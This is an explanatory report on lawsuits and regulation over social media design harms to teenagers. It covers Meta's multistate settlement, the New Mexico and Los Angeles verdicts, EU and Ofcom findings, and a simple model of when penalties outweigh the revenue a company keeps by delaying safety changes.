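With a penalty of 12, a platform whose rival is safe earns 95 by being safe and 93 by being unsafe, so it stays safe. If the rival is unsafe, it earns 85 by being safe and 88 by being unsafe, so it stays unsafe. Terms that take effect only when everyone accepts them are most useful here, because each platform earns more by being safe as long as the others are.

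The risk of adding a protection before competitors do depends on the protection. Demoting clickbait usually improves retention, so a platform can gain from it even if competitors don't follow. Hiding toxic posts alone is riskier. In a browser experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, it reduced the time users spent on the platform, and some of that time went to other social sites.

That makes it less costly for all platforms to act together, but it doesn't show that they would earn more than if none did. A time limit for teenagers seems closer to the second example. If every app closed after an hour, teenagers would see fewer ads in total, and the industry would earn less unless advertisers paid more or the companies avoided enough lawsuits.

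Meta's appeal to its rivals makes sense in either case, because Meta is already bound by the court order. In the second example, Meta earns 85 while its rival is unsafe and 95 if the rival follows. The rival earns 105 by refusing and 95 by agreeing, so it would join only if it expected a penalty of more than 10 for refusing. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement offers Google and TikTok a way to avoid future state lawsuits, but that they may object to the changes or to a price of about $5.3 billion.

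### Other verdicts and settlements

The consent judgment ended only the claims of the states that signed it. Individuals and school districts can still sue, and several other cases have produced verdicts or settlements.

| Case | Result | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Young woman v. Meta and Google, Los Angeles | $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against Google, March 2026 | Meta is appealing |
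| New Mexico v. Meta, youth safety | $375 million in penalties, March 2026; $567 million fund and limits on use, August 2026 | Meta is challenging both |
| Texas v. Meta | More than $1 billion, August 2026 | Settled |
| Florida v. Meta | None yet | Still in court in November 2026 |
| Kentucky school district v. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap | Settlements, by May 2026 | Next federal school trial due in January 2027 |
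| US Justice Department v. TikTok, children's privacy | $400 million, August 2026 | Settled |

The Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed their products in ways that contributed to a teenage girl's mental health problems. The damages are trivial for either company, but Rossini notes that thousands of similar claims are pending. The school-district trial due in January will feature Tucson's schools, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies.

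New Mexico's result was harsher than the multistate settlement. A jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law, and a court later ordered Meta to limit accounts of under-18s to 90 hours a month and to pay for a fund to reduce the harm. The time limit averages three hours a day, which is looser than the two-hour default elsewhere, and because it is monthly, a teenager could spend a whole weekend online without exceeding it.

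The two New Mexico awards total $942 million, or about $440 per state resident, compared with about $42 per resident in guaranteed payments under the multistate settlement. At New Mexico's rate, the settling states would have received roughly $127 billion, half of Meta's annual revenue. This helps explain why Meta settled, and why Florida's attorney general said the settling states had accepted "peanuts". But their payments are guaranteed, while Meta could still get the New Mexico awards reduced or overturned. Keller also mentions a $25 billion judgment that New Mexico won against Meta, but that case was about data privacy, not feeds or teenagers.

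TikTok also faces a Texas case that was due to go to trial in the fall, according to ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology publication. TikTok's federal settlement, reported in PBS News' *TikTok reaches $400 million settlement with Justice Department over children's privacy* (2026), concerned data about children, not the design of its feed.

These lawsuits rely on a distinction between what users post and how a company designs its product. Section 230, an American law, generally protects platforms from liability for users' posts. In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 does not block the state's claims about Meta's design. In August, in a case about a California law, a federal judge ruled that algorithmic feeds for minors are not protected speech.

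The free-speech question is not settled, though. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, calls the Meta agreement "jawboning", meaning that officials pressured a company to restrict speech that the Constitution would not let them restrict directly. Keller raises a similar concern and adds that users, including the teenagers affected, could not challenge the terms. The objection is strongest for limits on when people may read and post, and weaker for hidden like counts or muted notifications, which leave every post available.

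### European and British regulators

On July 10, 2026, the European Commission published preliminary findings that Instagram and Facebook break the Digital Services Act through addictive design. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommender systems. In April, it had preliminarily found that both services failed to keep out children under 13.

Preliminary findings are accusations that a company can answer before the Commission decides. They carry no fine, but a final decision could lead to a fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual revenue. At Meta's current pace of revenue, the maximum would be about $15.5 billion, more than the guaranteed settlement.

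The findings also address the feed more directly than the American agreement does, because they cover infinite scroll and personalised recommendations for adults as well as teenagers. If the Commission required Meta to change those features for everyone in the EU, the company could lose far more revenue than it will from a time limit for teenagers.

The British regulator, Ofcom, has had less success so far. It reported in 2026 that TikTok and YouTube had declined to make significant changes to their feeds. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue for breaking the Online Safety Act, but refusing a request from Ofcom doesn't necessarily break the law. Without a ruling that the current feeds are illegal, the maximum fine puts little pressure on either company.

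### When would a penalty outweigh the revenue?

Suppose a protection would reduce a company's revenue by R dollars a year, and the company delays it for T years. It risks a penalty of F dollars with probability p. If only money matters, the delay pays when

R × T > p × F

At Meta's current revenue, with a five-year delay and a penalty of $12.2 billion, the results are:

| Revenue the protection would lose | Revenue kept by delaying | Chance of penalty needed to deter the delay |
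|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1.3 billion | 11% |
| 0.5% | $6.5 billion | 53% |
| 1% | $12.9 billion | Even certainty is not enough |

A penalty of this size should therefore deter a company from delaying cheap protections, but not expensive ones. Limits on messages from strangers might be cheap, while ranking changes for all users could easily be expensive.

The table makes the penalty look like a stronger deterrent than it was, because it compares the whole sum with a single decision. The states sued over many features at once, so the amount for each one was much smaller. The payments also come years after the decisions, when the managers responsible may have left. On the other hand, Meta earned much less in 2020 than it does now, so the revenue it kept by delaying was smaller too. The formula also omits other consequences of a lawsuit, such as legal fees and the publication of embarrassing documents.

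Individual lawsuits would have the same effect only if many succeeded. To cost Meta 1 percent of its revenue, plaintiffs would have to win about 615 verdicts a year as large as the one in Los Angeles. That is conceivable because thousands of claims are pending, but Meta would probably settle many for less. A lawyer quoted in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, expects the remaining cases to be costly but not to make Meta's business model unviable.

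Suppose Europe supplies a quarter of Meta's revenue, and a less addictive design would reduce that part by 10 percent, or about $6.5 billion a year. A maximum European fine of $15.5 billion would exceed the roughly $13 billion Meta would keep by delaying the design for two years. But if Meta thought it had only a one-in-five chance of such a fine, the expected penalty would be $3.1 billion, less than six months of the revenue at stake.

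To change Meta's calculation, a penalty also has to depend on what the company does next. Meta owes its guaranteed instalments whether or not its feeds become safer, so they give it no reason to make further improvements. The prospect of new lawsuits does, as does the court order, because breaking it would bring Meta back before a judge. The order largely replaces Meta's own weighing of safety against revenue for the features it covers. But Meta's duty to keep the time limit and night block, the two measures that reduce use most directly, will end by early 2032 if its rivals don't follow.
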